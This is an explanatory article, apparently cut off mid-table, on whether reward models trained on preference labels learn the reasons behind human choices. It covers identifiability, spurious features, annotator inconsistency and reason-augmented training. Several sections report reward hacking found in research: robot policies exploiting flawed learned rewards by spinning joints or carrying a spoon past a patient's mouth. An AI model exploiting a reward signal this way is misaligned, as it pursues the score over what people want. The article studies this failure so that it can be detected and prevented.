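# Whether reward models learn the reasons behind human preferences, and how well they generalise

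## What a reward model learns from a preference label

A reward model scores the outputs of another model, usually a language model, by how much people would like them. Developers train it on preference labels, each of which records that a person, or a stand-in for one, preferred one output to another. They use comparisons because most people can choose between two answers, while nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer or a good summary. Reward models are part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which researchers first applied to games and robotics and which became widely known through ChatGPT.

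A preference label records which output a person chose, but not why. Someone who picks answer A over answer B may have caught a factual error in B, or may have skimmed both and taken the longer one, and the dataset entry is the same either way. A reward model trained on these labels can therefore predict them well from properties that did not influence the person's choice. This mistake stays hidden as long as those properties correlate with the properties that did influence it.

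### From comparisons to a score

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes how developers usually collect preference labels. An annotator reads a prompt and two responses, then marks a point on a rating scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Some scales have five points, including a tie; an early one at Anthropic had eight, so it didn't allow ties. Before training, developers commonly discard the strength of the preference and keep only its direction, so "slightly better" and "much better" are both reduced to one chosen response and one rejected response. Meta used the strength when it trained Llama 2 but dropped it for Llama 3, after seeing the benefit shrink at larger scale.

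The chosen response in a preference pair may still be wrong, just less wrong than the rejected one. Some labels also don't come from an annotator. For a mathematics problem, developers can automatically pair a right answer with a wrong one. For UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset of AI feedback, they paired the highest-rated response to a prompt with a randomly picked lower-rated one.

To get from labels to scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response a hidden score r and makes the probability of a preference depend only on the gap between two scores:

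P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Training then adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. This is the same as minimising the following loss, averaged over all pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

The loss falls whenever the chosen response's score rises relative to the rejected one's, and it has no term for why the annotator preferred that response. The model can therefore lower the loss by using any feature of the text that helps predict which response was chosen, whether or not the annotator cared about it.

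Reward models come in three forms. A scalar reward model is a language model with an added output layer that turns its internal state at the end of a response into a single number. An implicit reward model is a language model trained on preferences without an added layer, and its score measures how much more probable a response is under the trained model than under the starting model. A generative reward model is a language model that writes an assessment of the responses and then gives a verdict.

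Developers use the scores in two main ways. They can generate several responses to a prompt and keep the one with the highest score (best-of-N sampling), or they can train a policy, the model that produces the responses, to obtain high scores. The common training objective, given in *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024), is to maximise the average score minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model it started from. Both uses apply the reward model to responses that no annotator has compared.

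### A worked example: correctness and length

Suppose that two numbers describe every response, its correctness and its length. The annotators care only about correctness. It so happens, however, that correct answers run longer, and in every training pair the chosen response is ahead by 1 on correctness and by 3 on length, in whatever units the developers have scaled length to. The reward is linear:

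r = w₁ × correctness + w₂ × length.

On each training pair the score gap is w₁ + 3w₂. The gradient of the loss with respect to the two weights is −σ(−(w₁ + 3w₂)) × (1, 3). Its size changes during training, but it always lies along (1, 3). Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so every step adds a positive multiple of (1, 3). If the weights start at zero, then after every step they equal c × (1, 3) for some positive c.

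The score gap on a training pair is then c × (1 × 1 + 3 × 3) = 10c, which is positive. Label accuracy, the share of pairs on which the reward model gives the preferred output the higher score, is therefore 100%. It is also 100% on any held-out pairs of the same kind, so the usual check on unseen data does not detect a problem.

When the correct answer is the shorter one, with the difference (1, −3), the gap is c × (1 − 9) = −8c, so the model scores the wrong answer higher. With c = 0.5, the model gives the chosen response a probability of 99.3% on the training pairs, but gives the correct answer only 1.8% on this reversed pair. The loss on the training pairs keeps falling as c grows, so longer training keeps increasing c and makes the model more confident on both kinds of pair, including in the wrong answer on the reversed pair.

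Other weights fit the training data exactly as well. The weights (10c, 0) ignore length, give the same gap of 10c on every training pair, and get the reversed pair right. The weights (0, 10c/3) ignore correctness and also give a gap of 10c. Which weights the model learns therefore depends on the training procedure, and even on the units used for length. If the developers had scaled length so that the difference was 0.5 instead of 3, training would have produced the weights c × (1, 0.5), and the correct answer would have scored 0.75c higher in the reversed pair, even though the annotators and their reasons were the same.

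Length is a spurious feature here, meaning that it goes with preferred outputs in the training data but is not why people preferred them. Real reward models can draw on far more than two features. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) surveys studies in which reward models and language-model judges favoured longer answers, more confident-sounding answers, and style over content. In the toy case, if half of the training pairs had the difference (1, −3), the pushes on the length weight would cancel and it would stay at zero. Adding more pairs of the original kind would not help.

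### What preference data can identify without limit

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) defines a quantity for this, called connectivity. For two candidate reward models, it divides how much their score gaps differ on the training comparisons by how much their scores differ on the test distribution. Connectivity is the smallest value of this ratio over all pairs of candidates. The paper's bound on the error of the learned score gaps is proportional to one over connectivity. In the correctness-and-length example, two models whose weights differ by (3, −1) have the same score gap on every training pair, because 3 × 1 − 1 × 3 = 0. Connectivity is therefore zero, and the bound gives no guarantee at any sample size.

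In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) ask which reward functions would still fit infinite data of a given type. If more than one fits, the reward is only partially identifiable. They work with Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between states and collects a reward at each transition. Their preference data are comparisons between trajectories, the paths the agent takes.

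What a reward model can learn from preference labels depends on which comparisons the annotator makes and how the annotator errs. If the annotator repeatedly compares every possible pair of trajectory fragments, and makes errors that follow the Bradley–Terry model, with more mistakes on close calls than on clear ones, then the data determine the reward of every transition that can occur. They determine the size of the rewards as well as their order, because how often the annotator chooses one fragment over another shows the difference between their scores.

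If the annotator compares only whole trajectories from the starting states, more reward functions fit the same labels. The labels stay the same under potential shaping, which shifts reward between steps in a way that cancels out over the whole trajectory. They also stay the same whatever reward is assigned to transitions that the agent never reaches. An annotator who never errs provides less information than a noisy one, because error-free labels show only the order of the trajectories. Doubling every reward, for instance, leaves all of these labels unchanged.

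In principle, then, preference data can identify a great deal, but only if the comparisons cover everything and the noise has exactly the assumed form. The (1, 3) example breaks the coverage condition. Skalse and colleagues treat a related case, in which someone learns a reward in one environment and uses it in another. If the two environments lead to very different states, there is no guarantee, and the learned reward in the new states depends mostly on the algorithm's inductive bias, meaning whatever leads it to settle on one fit among many. In the (1, 3) example, that bias came from the starting weights and the units of length.

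Some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless. Adding the same constant to every score changes neither the rankings nor the best policy. With language models, the constant can even differ between prompts, because each comparison is between responses to the same prompt. Scores for different prompts therefore need not share a scale. *ResponseRank*, a 2025 paper on learning the strength of preferences, limits meaningful comparisons to items or features that similar training comparisons connect. If the data only compare poems with other poems, they don't determine how a poem's score relates to the score of a piece of code.

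The Bradley–Terry assumption can also be false, and Pukdee and colleagues prove that training then converges on the closest set of preferences that satisfies it. In their simulations with 131,072 comparisons, the average error in the predicted preference probability was 2.8 percentage points when the assumption held and 6.6 when it failed. They note that making the chosen response by editing the rejected one may well violate the assumption.

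The annotators themselves impose a harder limit. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models a person whose choice depends on how much they value each option, how much attention they pay, and a default leaning that operates regardless. For any candidate reward, there is a set of defaults under which the person would make exactly the observed choices at the observed rates. Neither a larger network nor more labels of the same sort can solve this problem. Separating value from attention and habit requires an added assumption or another kind of evidence. This matters for the study of reasons because a reward model can predict a label correctly by reproducing a choice that the annotator would not make after checking the facts, such as taking the longer answer because checking is tedious.

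### Four tests of capturing the reason

The claim that a reward model has captured people's reasons can mean at least four things, each with its own test:

- Label agreement: the model picks the output that the person picked.
- Feature sensitivity: its score moves with the features that moved the person, and not with others.
- Stated reasons: it writes down the reasons that the person gave.
- Internal computation: it computes its score from those reasons.

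A reward model's agreement with preference labels does not show how sensitive it is to each feature. The (1, 3) model agrees with every label, yet a one-unit change in length moves its score three times as much as a one-unit change in correctness. Held-out pairs cannot expose this if length and correctness are correlated in them as they were in training. Detecting it requires varying length and correctness separately and measuring how the score changes.

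A reward model can also be sensitive to the right features and still fail a test of stated reasons. A scalar reward model outputs only a score, so it gives no reasons. A generative one produces an assessment and a verdict, and training that improves the verdict need not improve the assessment. The two tests also use different standards, because what influenced an annotator can differ from the reason the annotator gives. For example, an annotator swayed by length may write that the answer was "more thorough". A reward model that correctly reported length as the cause would then disagree with the written rationale.

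There is direct evidence that models can agree with the labels and still give the wrong reasons. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares the reasons that models wrote with those that expert annotators had written. In one case, the prompt asked for advertisements with a limit of 100 characters, and two OpenAI models from 2025, o3 and o3-mini, both picked the same response as the annotator. The annotator gave four reasons, and o3 gave three of them, including that the other response broke the limit. None of the four appeared in o3-mini's answer, which cited emojis and the winning response's description of itself as under 100 characters. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports the same pattern of correct labels with flawed critiques, and finds it very rare in mathematics, where bad reasoning seldom produces the right answer. The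 pattern is much more likely when a model chooses between two responses, because a random guess is right half the time.

Even if a reward model's written reasons match the annotator's, the model may have computed its verdict from something else. For example, it could internally select the longer response and then write an argument that this response is correct. On pairs like those in the example, its reasons would match the annotator's every time. One method of training generative reward models, which Mahan and colleagues call post-rationalisation, may encourage this. A model is given the right verdict and writes a rationale for it, and the reward model then trains on that text. The reward model may well use its own reasoning when it judges new pairs, but the quality of the prose is no evidence that it does. To find out, one would have to alter the written assessment and check whether the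 verdict changes to match, or trace the computation inside the network.

A reward model could pass the internal test without passing the written one. A scalar reward model produces no text, but it could still compute its score from exactly the features that mattered to people.

### Four kinds of distribution shift

A reward model that fails the sensitivity test may do no harm while it scores pairs like those it was trained on. The failure appears under distribution shift, when the data the model has to score differ from its training data. Four kinds of shift recur in the literature, and they cause different problems for a reward model.

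New prompts bring topics and tasks that the training comparisons did not cover. Pukdee and colleagues trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four preference datasets and tested them on the same UltraFeedback pairs, which another reward model had relabelled. The model trained on UltraFeedback reached 82.2% accuracy, compared with 78.4% for SHP, 74.8% for PKU-SafeRLHF and 74.0% for HH-RLHF. The last two datasets lean towards safety and had the lowest connectivity to the test pairs. Four datasets are limited evidence, and they differ in their responses as well as their prompts, so the drop in accuracy may not be due to prompts alone.

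A reward model can encounter unfamiliar responses to familiar prompts, typically because a different language model wrote them. Language models differ in phrasing and layout, so a feature that separated good responses from bad in one model's outputs may not do so in another's. According to Lambert, this is why developers prefer to collect comparisons on outputs from the model family they are training.

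Gehrmann notes that raters' culture and experience can lead to drastically different judgements of the same text. A reward model can therefore capture one group's reasons perfectly and still predict a new group's preferences poorly, so a drop in accuracy on the new group is not by itself a sign that the model learned a spurious feature.

Unlike the other shifts, the one caused by optimisation is partly due to the reward model itself. During training, a policy moves towards whatever scores highly, including outputs unlike anything in the comparisons, where the score is least reliable. Researchers call the resulting damage overoptimisation. In the worked example, a policy gains three times as much from a unit of length as from a unit of correctness. If length is also easier to increase, the policy will write longer answers instead of more correct ones. The KL penalty limits how far the policy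 can move, but does not correct the weights the reward model gives to length and correctness.

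## Simulated robots whose true reward is known

In a simulation, researchers can write the reward function and use it to label every pair, so they know the reason for each label, which they never do with human annotators. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) uses simulated robots in this way to test whether a reward model that predicts the labels has also learned the reasons for them. The paper defines causal confusion as a model's reliance on something that correlates with the cause of a label rather than on the cause itself. It defines reward misidentification as the case where a reward model has low error on test pairs but a policy trained on it behaves badly.

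### Accurate reward models, failed policies

The main experiment covers three tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm must bring its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot arm carries food on a spoon to a patient's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm. The true reward in Reacher is minus the distance to the target, minus a penalty for strong torques. The other two tasks add terms for things like spilled food and the force on the person.

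For each task the researchers trained an expert policy on the true reward, then degraded it by replacing between 0% and 100% of its actions with random ones. This gave them 324 trajectories. They used the true reward to label all 52,326 possible pairs, and trained a small neural network on the labels with the Bradley–Terry loss. The network's inputs included everything needed to work out the true reward, along with irrelevant readings such as joint angles. The test set was 1,770 pairs from 60 new trajectories.

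They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward, for a million steps each, and averaged the results over three random seeds.

| Task | Label accuracy on test pairs | Success of policy trained on learned reward | Success of policy trained on true reward | Learned reward's score for the first policy | Learned reward's score for the second policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
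| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% | 45.0 | 3.4 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% | 277.2 | 124.0 |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% | 16.6 | 10.3 |

A policy can perform badly because its reward is wrong or because reinforcement learning failed to find the behaviour that the reward favours. The last two columns of the table show which happened here. If training had failed, the second policy would have outscored the first on the learned reward, even though the first was trained to maximise it. The first policy scored higher in all three tasks, so training had worked, and the fault was in the learned reward, which scored spinning, flailing and misplaced spoons above success.

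In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the learned reward was roughly right and the failure lay in policy training. With the largest dataset, the policy trained on the true reward scored 816 under the learned reward, while the policy trained on the learned reward scored only 191. The true reward in HalfCheetah depends almost entirely on forward speed, which was one of the network's inputs. Tien and colleagues chose their three main tasks because those tasks exhibit misidentification, so the results do not show how common it is.

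### How the feeding reward went wrong

Let d be the spoon's position along a front-to-back line through the patient's mouth. d is negative in front of the face, zero at the mouth and positive behind it. The true reward falls as the spoon gets farther from the mouth, so along this line it behaves like −|d|.

Most trajectories approach the mouth from the front, where d is negative and −|d| equals d. A score that rises with d therefore ranks these trajectories correctly. It is also easier to learn, because d is one of the network's inputs, whereas the network would have to compute |d|.

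The two formulas give different values once the spoon passes the mouth. Both terms are 0 at the mouth, but at d = 5 the true term has fallen to −5 while the learned term has risen to +5. Training on the learned score therefore rewards a policy for carrying the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head.

The true reward depends on the spoon's position relative to the mouth, but the network learned the wrong function of it. In the correctness-and-length example, the model instead gave weight to a property that the annotators did not care about. Removing irrelevant inputs can't correct a wrong function of a relevant one, and it brought no benefit in Feeding.

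The Reacher failure did involve an irrelevant input. Tien and colleagues traced it with saliency maps, which plot the gradient of the learned score with respect to each input at each time step. The score rose slightly with joint speed because the training data contained somewhat more states with both high speed and high reward. This small weight hardly matters on ordinary trajectories, but a policy can spin the joints so fast that speed dominates the score. The reward model correctly ranked a folded arm below an arm at the target, yet it gave a far higher score to an arm that folded and then spun.

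In Feeding, the map showed an almost constant positive gradient on d, whereas the gradient of a correct reward would change sign at the mouth. Researchers can recognise these gradients as errors only if they know the true reward, which they don't when the labels come from people.

### What made the confusion worse

Irrelevant inputs hurt performance most visibly in Reacher, where it fell almost in proportion to the number the network received. Removing them all improved the policy drastically but raised test accuracy only slightly, so test accuracy barely reflected the problem.

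Larger networks helped consistently only in Feeding with the largest dataset. In one comparison, Tien and colleagues measured the distance between the learned and true reward functions using EPIC, which depends on the states used to compute it. The larger network was closer to the true reward than the smaller one on the reward model's training data (0.210 against 0.233), but further away on the states that the policies visited (0.707 against 0.598).

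The researchers also simulated annotators who make mistakes. One followed the Bradley–Terry model and mislabelled about 3% of pairs, one gave earlier moments less weight, one skipped pairs in which both trajectories were poor, and one flipped 10% of labels at random. Test accuracy stayed high, but the policies got much worse. Some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse policies than models with 98.5% that had trained on less data. Skalse and colleagues' result that Bradley–Terry errors help to identify a reward assumes unlimited labels on every possible comparison. In these experiments, where the labels covered only some comparisons, the same kind of error did harm, and adding more of the noisy labels seemed to increase it.

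Hiding a cause of the preferences from the reward model had the clearest effect. When the reward model for Feeding received no information about the food, the policy brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and succeeded in only 4.0% of runs. A policy that also lacked this information but trained on the true reward succeeded in 99.0%. The robot could therefore do the task without observing the food, but the reward model could not learn what the labels depended on. With complete inputs, the learned reward in this comparison led to 97.3% success, well above the 60.3% in the main experiment, probably because the network was larger. This was the only setting where increasing the network's size kept improving results.

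Reward learning failed on the Itch Scratching task even with more data, a larger network, perfect labels, and inputs that included all the causes and nothing irrelevant. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the right place, has moved far enough since the last contact, and does not press too hard. The network had the readings it needed to work this out but did not combine them. Performance rose sharply once the researchers added an input that directly indicated whether a scratch had occurred. A network can therefore have all the relevant information and still fail to combine it into the concept that the labels depend on.

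Tien and colleagues tried two remedies, and neither worked. First, they trained another network to estimate how far the policy had strayed from the reward model's training data, and subtracted that estimate from the reward. The policy exploited this network's errors too, and performance got worse. Second, they collected new labels over 50 rounds, each time comparing ten new trajectories from the current policy with one another and with the old ones. The policies still performed poorly even though test error stayed very low, which theorists call low error with high regret.

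### Choosing more informative comparisons

Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, had more success with selecting what to label. They use "reward confusion" to mean causal confusion in a reward model, and "offline" to mean that the reward model learns from a fixed set of recordings. They built six small grid-world tasks. In three, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples while it moves and settles when it stops. If the recordings show the agent walking straight to the goal and stopping there, still water predicts success. A reward model can then learn to reward still water, which the agent can produce by stopping anywhere. In the other three tasks, the goal usually has a particular position or colour in the training data, but the test removes this pattern.

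Their algorithm, IMPEC, uses half of its 300 comparisons to rank recordings chosen to reduce the reward model's uncertainty the most. It then derives further labels from the ranking (if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C). In a task where the agent has to cross a row of lava, IMPEC's average return was 17.7, compared with 8.7 for ordinary preference learning with the same number of comparisons. Most of the difference came from how often a run learned the wrong goal, which varied with the random seed. In an experiment with 25 runs per method, ordinary training failed six times and IMPEC twice, a gap that could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Ordinary training became as stable as IMPEC when it had 1,500 labelled pairs. The paper counts this as ten times IMPEC's data, but that leaves out the 150 comparisons IMPEC used for sorting.

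Better selection requires recordings in which one competing feature appears without the other. If every agent in the available recordings stops only at the goal, no ranking of them can distinguish reaching the goal from stilling the water.

### Adding the reason to the label

An annotator can settle that ambiguity by stating which feature mattered. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) turns such statements into extra training data. It assumes that any feature the annotator doesn't mention is irrelevant, so it swaps that feature's values between the two options and keeps the label. In the correctness-and-length example, if an annotator mentions only correctness, each (1, 3) pair produces an extra (1, −3) pair, which cancels the original's effect on the length weight. The method requires a list of swappable features and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of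 them. In the paper's user study, the richer questions did not significantly increase people's effort.

Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, use a sentence instead of a feature list. Their method, ReCouPLe, passes the reason ("the cube is larger") through a frozen language model, which converts it into a vector ψ. The same language model converts a description of the task into a vector θ. A trainable network converts each trajectory into a vector φ, and the trajectory's score is

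r = φ · θ.

ReCouPLe splits this score by projecting φ onto the direction of the reason:

r_reason = (φ · ψ)(ψ · θ) / ‖ψ‖², and r_rest = r − r_reason.

Suppose the chosen trajectory scores 3 along the reason and 4 on the rest, while the rejected one scores 1 and 1. The usual Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the total gap of 5, wherever it comes from. The stricter version of ReCouPLe minimises

−log σ(r_reason(chosen) − r_reason(rejected)) + λ × (r_rest(chosen) − r_rest(rejected))²,

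plus a small penalty that stops r_reason from taking over the whole score. The first term counts only the gap of 2 along the reason. The second penalises the gap of 3 elsewhere, so training has to move the explanation for the label into the direction that the reason names. A looser version only asks the gap along the reason to exceed the gap in the rest, and adds the usual loss on the total score. That suits data in which several things matter at once. In both versions the reasons are needed only during training, because scoring a new trajectory takes just φ and θ.

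Freezing the language model also limits the method, because training can't change ψ · θ. If the vectors for the task description and the reason overlap little, φ must become very large before the reason can affect the score. In the cube experiments they overlap heavily, since the task description already mentions the larger cube.

### Colour swaps and a new task

In those experiments a robot arm has to handle the larger of two cubes. During training the larger cube is always red in the Pick and Pull tasks and always blue in Place and Push. At test time the colours are swapped. The table gives label accuracy on the swapped Pick task for networks trained on two or four tasks, with either numerical readings or camera images as input.

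| Training method | Readings, two tasks | Readings, four tasks | Images, two tasks | Images, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick only, no reasons | 54.0% | 54.0% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| Several tasks, no reasons | 60.0% | 70.7% | 16.7% | 53.3% |
| Several tasks, reasons in an extra loss term | 62.0% | 70.0% | 29.0% | 80.7% |
| ReCouPLe, strict | 82.0% | 77.3% | 70.7% | 96.0% |
| ReCouPLe, loose | 63.3% | 60.0% | 43.3% | 96.0% |

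Guessing would give 50%, so 16.7% means the model was using colour systematically. Adding tasks with the opposite colour rule helped even without reasons, because the data then contained a partial counterexample. The third row uses the same reasons as ReCouPLe but lets the rest of the score explain the label. When Hwang and colleagues allowed this in ReCouPLe, its average accuracy after the swap fell from 87.2% to 72.6% in the two-task setting. Most of the gain on numerical readings therefore comes from ruling out other explanations, and supplying the reason alone does little.

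The paper's claim of up to 1.5 times the accuracy matches ReCouPLe's 82.0% against 54.0% for a model trained without reasons or other tasks. The ratio is about 1.4 against the model trained on the same tasks without reasons. On the swapped Pull task with readings, the strict version of ReCouPLe reached 86.0%, below the 90.7% of the model trained on several tasks without reasons. A separate test swapped background colours in two pushing tasks. The looser version scored 79.3% and 90.0%, while the models without reasons scored below 40%.

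To test transfer, the researchers trained on three tasks, including one in which the robot lifts a puck over a wall, and tested on the same task without the wall. Accuracy was 66.3% for the strict version and 62.7% for the looser one, compared with 54.7% without reasons. The test had 100 pairs, so each figure has a sampling error of about 5 points. Policies trained with ReCouPLe's scores performed up to twice as well as the alternatives on this task. It was the only new task tested, so the results give limited support to the claim about new tasks in general.

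### Where the reasons came from

All of ReCouPLe's reasons were synthetic. In the main cube experiment, every pair carried the same sentence, which was true of every pair. In the puck tasks, a program picked one component of the true reward at random, favouring those that contributed more to the preferred trajectory's lead, and used the matching phrase from a list of 15. For example, contributions of 2, 0 and −1 would give probabilities of about 84%, 11% and 4%. The stated reason was therefore usually the feature that caused the label, and only occasionally one on which the preferred trajectory had done worse.

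ReCouPLe did not depend on exact wording. With 16 paraphrases in place of the single sentence, the strict version's accuracy on the swapped Pick task rose from 82.0% to 86.7%. With reasons on only a quarter of the pairs, it was still 78.3%. Hwang and colleagues did not systematically test wrong reasons. The loss checks the reason only against the label, so if an annotator wrote "because it is red" in the original training data, the same mechanism would push the score towards colour, and the labels would fit that reason perfectly.

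Transfer also depends on the same reasons recurring across tasks. The new puck task shares "lifts puck cleanly" and "finishes at goal spot" with a training task, and its other phrases differ from phrases used in training by little more than the word "goal" in place of "waypoint". People explaining their choices in their own words may be less consistent.

*Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026) had people compare 350 pairs of simulated off-road drives and pick reasons for their choices from a fixed list, such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path". The reward model learned to predict both the choices and the reasons. Three judges then compared the resulting policies without knowing which was which. At the lower of two weights on the learned reward, they favoured the policy in 33% of comparisons when its reward model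 had trained on choices alone, and in 65% when it had also trained on reasons. When a penalty on large or abruptly changing scores was used instead of reasons, the figure was 68%. At the higher weight, the figures were 23%, 67% and 82% respectively. Much of the apparent benefit of reasons could therefore come from steadier scores.

In this design, the network predicts the reasons through a separate output, so it could correctly predict "safe clearance" and still compute the score from something else. ReCouPLe's projection links the reason to the score during training, but Hwang and colleagues have not yet tested it with reasons that people gave.

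## Whether human preference labels contain consistent reasons

A person may have no consistent reason for a label, unlike the simulated annotators in the robot experiments. Someone comparing two replies may have no opinion, form one on the spot, or judge by a different standard from other people. A reward model can learn people's reasons only if those reasons are consistent enough to produce a pattern in the labels.

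### When one person rates the same thing twice

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) examines annotators who judged the same or nearly the same item more than once. It uses PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies, and PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. It counts a pair of ratings as inconsistent if the same person's scores differed by at least 15 points.

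In the paper's main analysis of PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent. In a robustness check with the same similarity threshold, 24,138 of 43,933 pairs (54.9%) were inconsistent. These figures are hard to reconcile, so the true rate is uncertain. For PluriHarms, 35.7% of 673 pairs were inconsistent, but the researchers expected one prompt to get a higher rating than the other in 392 of the 673.

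The clearest evidence comes from the remaining 281 pairs, which cover three requests that each appeared in two wordings. The two ratings were within 15 points in 70.8% of pairs and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. However, a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent. Annotators rated one reactor wording 14.9 points above the other on average, so they may have seen a real difference in meaning.

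In 44 cases from PRISM, an annotator gave clearly different scores to an identical exchange. One annotator rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, meaning answers from people who have no real opinion, and 14 as constructed preferences, which people assemble from whatever seems relevant at the time. In one of those 14, an annotator gave 87 and 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. A reader could find that reply either balanced or evasive. The researchers picked the 44 cases for their inconsistency, so the cases don't show how common the problem is.

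Both categories come from older research on surveys and decisions. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same political questions at different times correlated only weakly. Later experiments found that people choose differently when a treatment is described as having a "90% survival rate" than when it is described as having a "10% mortality rate".

These changes in ratings don't necessarily affect the comparisons that reward models usually train on. An annotator who is stricter one day may lower every score by 20 points and still prefer the same reply. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons probably reflect stable preferences, especially when the replies clearly differ in quality. They are mainly concerned with value judgements, such as those about political neutrality or harm.

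### What happens when inconsistent raters are removed

To measure inconsistency more broadly, Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as privacy and self-harm. They then divided the variance of each annotator's ratings within a theme by the average variance of random samples of that annotator's ratings. A ratio near 1 means the annotator's ratings vary about as much within the theme as across randomly chosen prompts.

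Removing the annotators with high ratios changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Annotators with below-median ratios gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the rest. Removing the rest would raise the overall average by only about half that gap, although the paper's abstract presents the full 13.2 points as the effect of filtering.

This ratio does not measure whether people repeat their own judgements. Suppose an annotator rates a mild prompt about animal cruelty 20 and a graphic one 90. The ratings vary widely within the theme, but both may follow from one firm standard. An annotator who rates both prompts 95, and rates other themes low, looks more consistent. The filter may therefore remove people who make finer distinctions, which could partly explain why the remaining annotators give higher ratings. The 18.6% figure shows how much the majority verdict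 depends on who does the rating, but the filtered labels may be no closer to what people want, and the paper leaves open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

### Which features predict people's choices

Another way to look for reasons is to find which differences between responses predict the choice. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) did this for seven preference datasets without specifying the features in advance.

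The researchers converted both responses in each pair into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent their content, and subtracted one from the other. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites such a list as a few active features, to describe each difference with about four features out of 32. A language model examined pairs in which a feature was strong and described the feature in words, such as "uses emojis". They used logistic regression to estimate how each feature changed a response's chance of being preferred, after controlling for length. They excluded questions with objectively correct answers, because embeddings are unlikely to capture correctness.

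These features predicted the labels with an average AUC of 0.672, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A reward model trained on the same kind of data reached 0.766. The labels therefore contain regularities that people can name, and a few features account for about two thirds of the reward model's improvement over chance. But the regularities differ between datasets and sometimes conflict:

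| Issue | Feature and its effect in one dataset | Feature and its effect in another |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | LMArena: refuses the request, −31 points | HH-RLHF: complies with violent or illegal requests, −14 |
| Certainty | Reddit: gives a definitive answer, +8 | PRISM: asserts definitive opinions, −8 |
| Practical advice | Reddit: anecdotes or encouragement instead of guidance, +10 | Community Alignment: practical steps over advice on mindset, +17 |
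| Tone | Reddit: slang or informal language, +7 | PRISM: neutral, formal tone, +9 |

The numbers are percentage-point changes in the predicted win rate. LMArena is a website where users compare chatbots, and Community Alignment is a dataset of responses that a language model wrote to express diverse values. Each dataset had its own autoencoder, so the features in a row don't match exactly. Movva and colleagues therefore had a language model apply identical descriptions to 10,000 pairs from each dataset. The conflicts remained. For example, flippant jokes helped a response on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it in HH-RLHF.

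People with stable reasons could still produce these conflicts. A joke may suit a Reddit thread but annoy someone who wants help, so both groups could be choosing the reply that fits the setting. In Community Alignment, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered a response's win rate by 34 points, even though 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically centre or left-leaning. The researchers read the examples and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the prompt. The annotators were probably rejecting irrelevant material, but a reward model could learn to penalise mentions of sustainability even where they are relevant.

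LMArena's preference labels count against refusals because users often chose responses that complied with harmful requests. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 response pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, then trained a new reward model. Its accuracy on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a test for reward models, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%. Random guessing would score 25%. The reward model became safer because the researchers replaced the users' preference with their own standard.

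### Reasons that people give after choosing

Asking annotators for their reasons may not reveal them, because people can misreport why they chose something. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued this in 1977. In one of their experiments, shoppers compared identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the pair on the far right, but none gave its position as a reason.

Movva and colleagues compared their features with explanations that Community Alignment annotators had written. In a sample of 5,000 pairs, a language model judged that 60.4% of the explanations matched at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features. The explanations therefore usually describe real differences between the responses, but an active feature shows only that the responses differ in that way, not that the annotator chose one because of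 it.

### How one score combines several standards

Even if every annotator has a stable reason, a dataset that mixes their labels may not reflect any of those reasons. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity, the instructions they received, or their mood.

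They prove that a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on such data ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average win rate against the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, equal sampling of all pairs, and a model that can assign any score to any response.

Suppose that 60% of raters care only about accuracy and 40% only about brevity. They compare four answers to the same question:

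| Answer | Accuracy out of 10 | Words | Average share of comparisons won | Fitted Bradley–Terry score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
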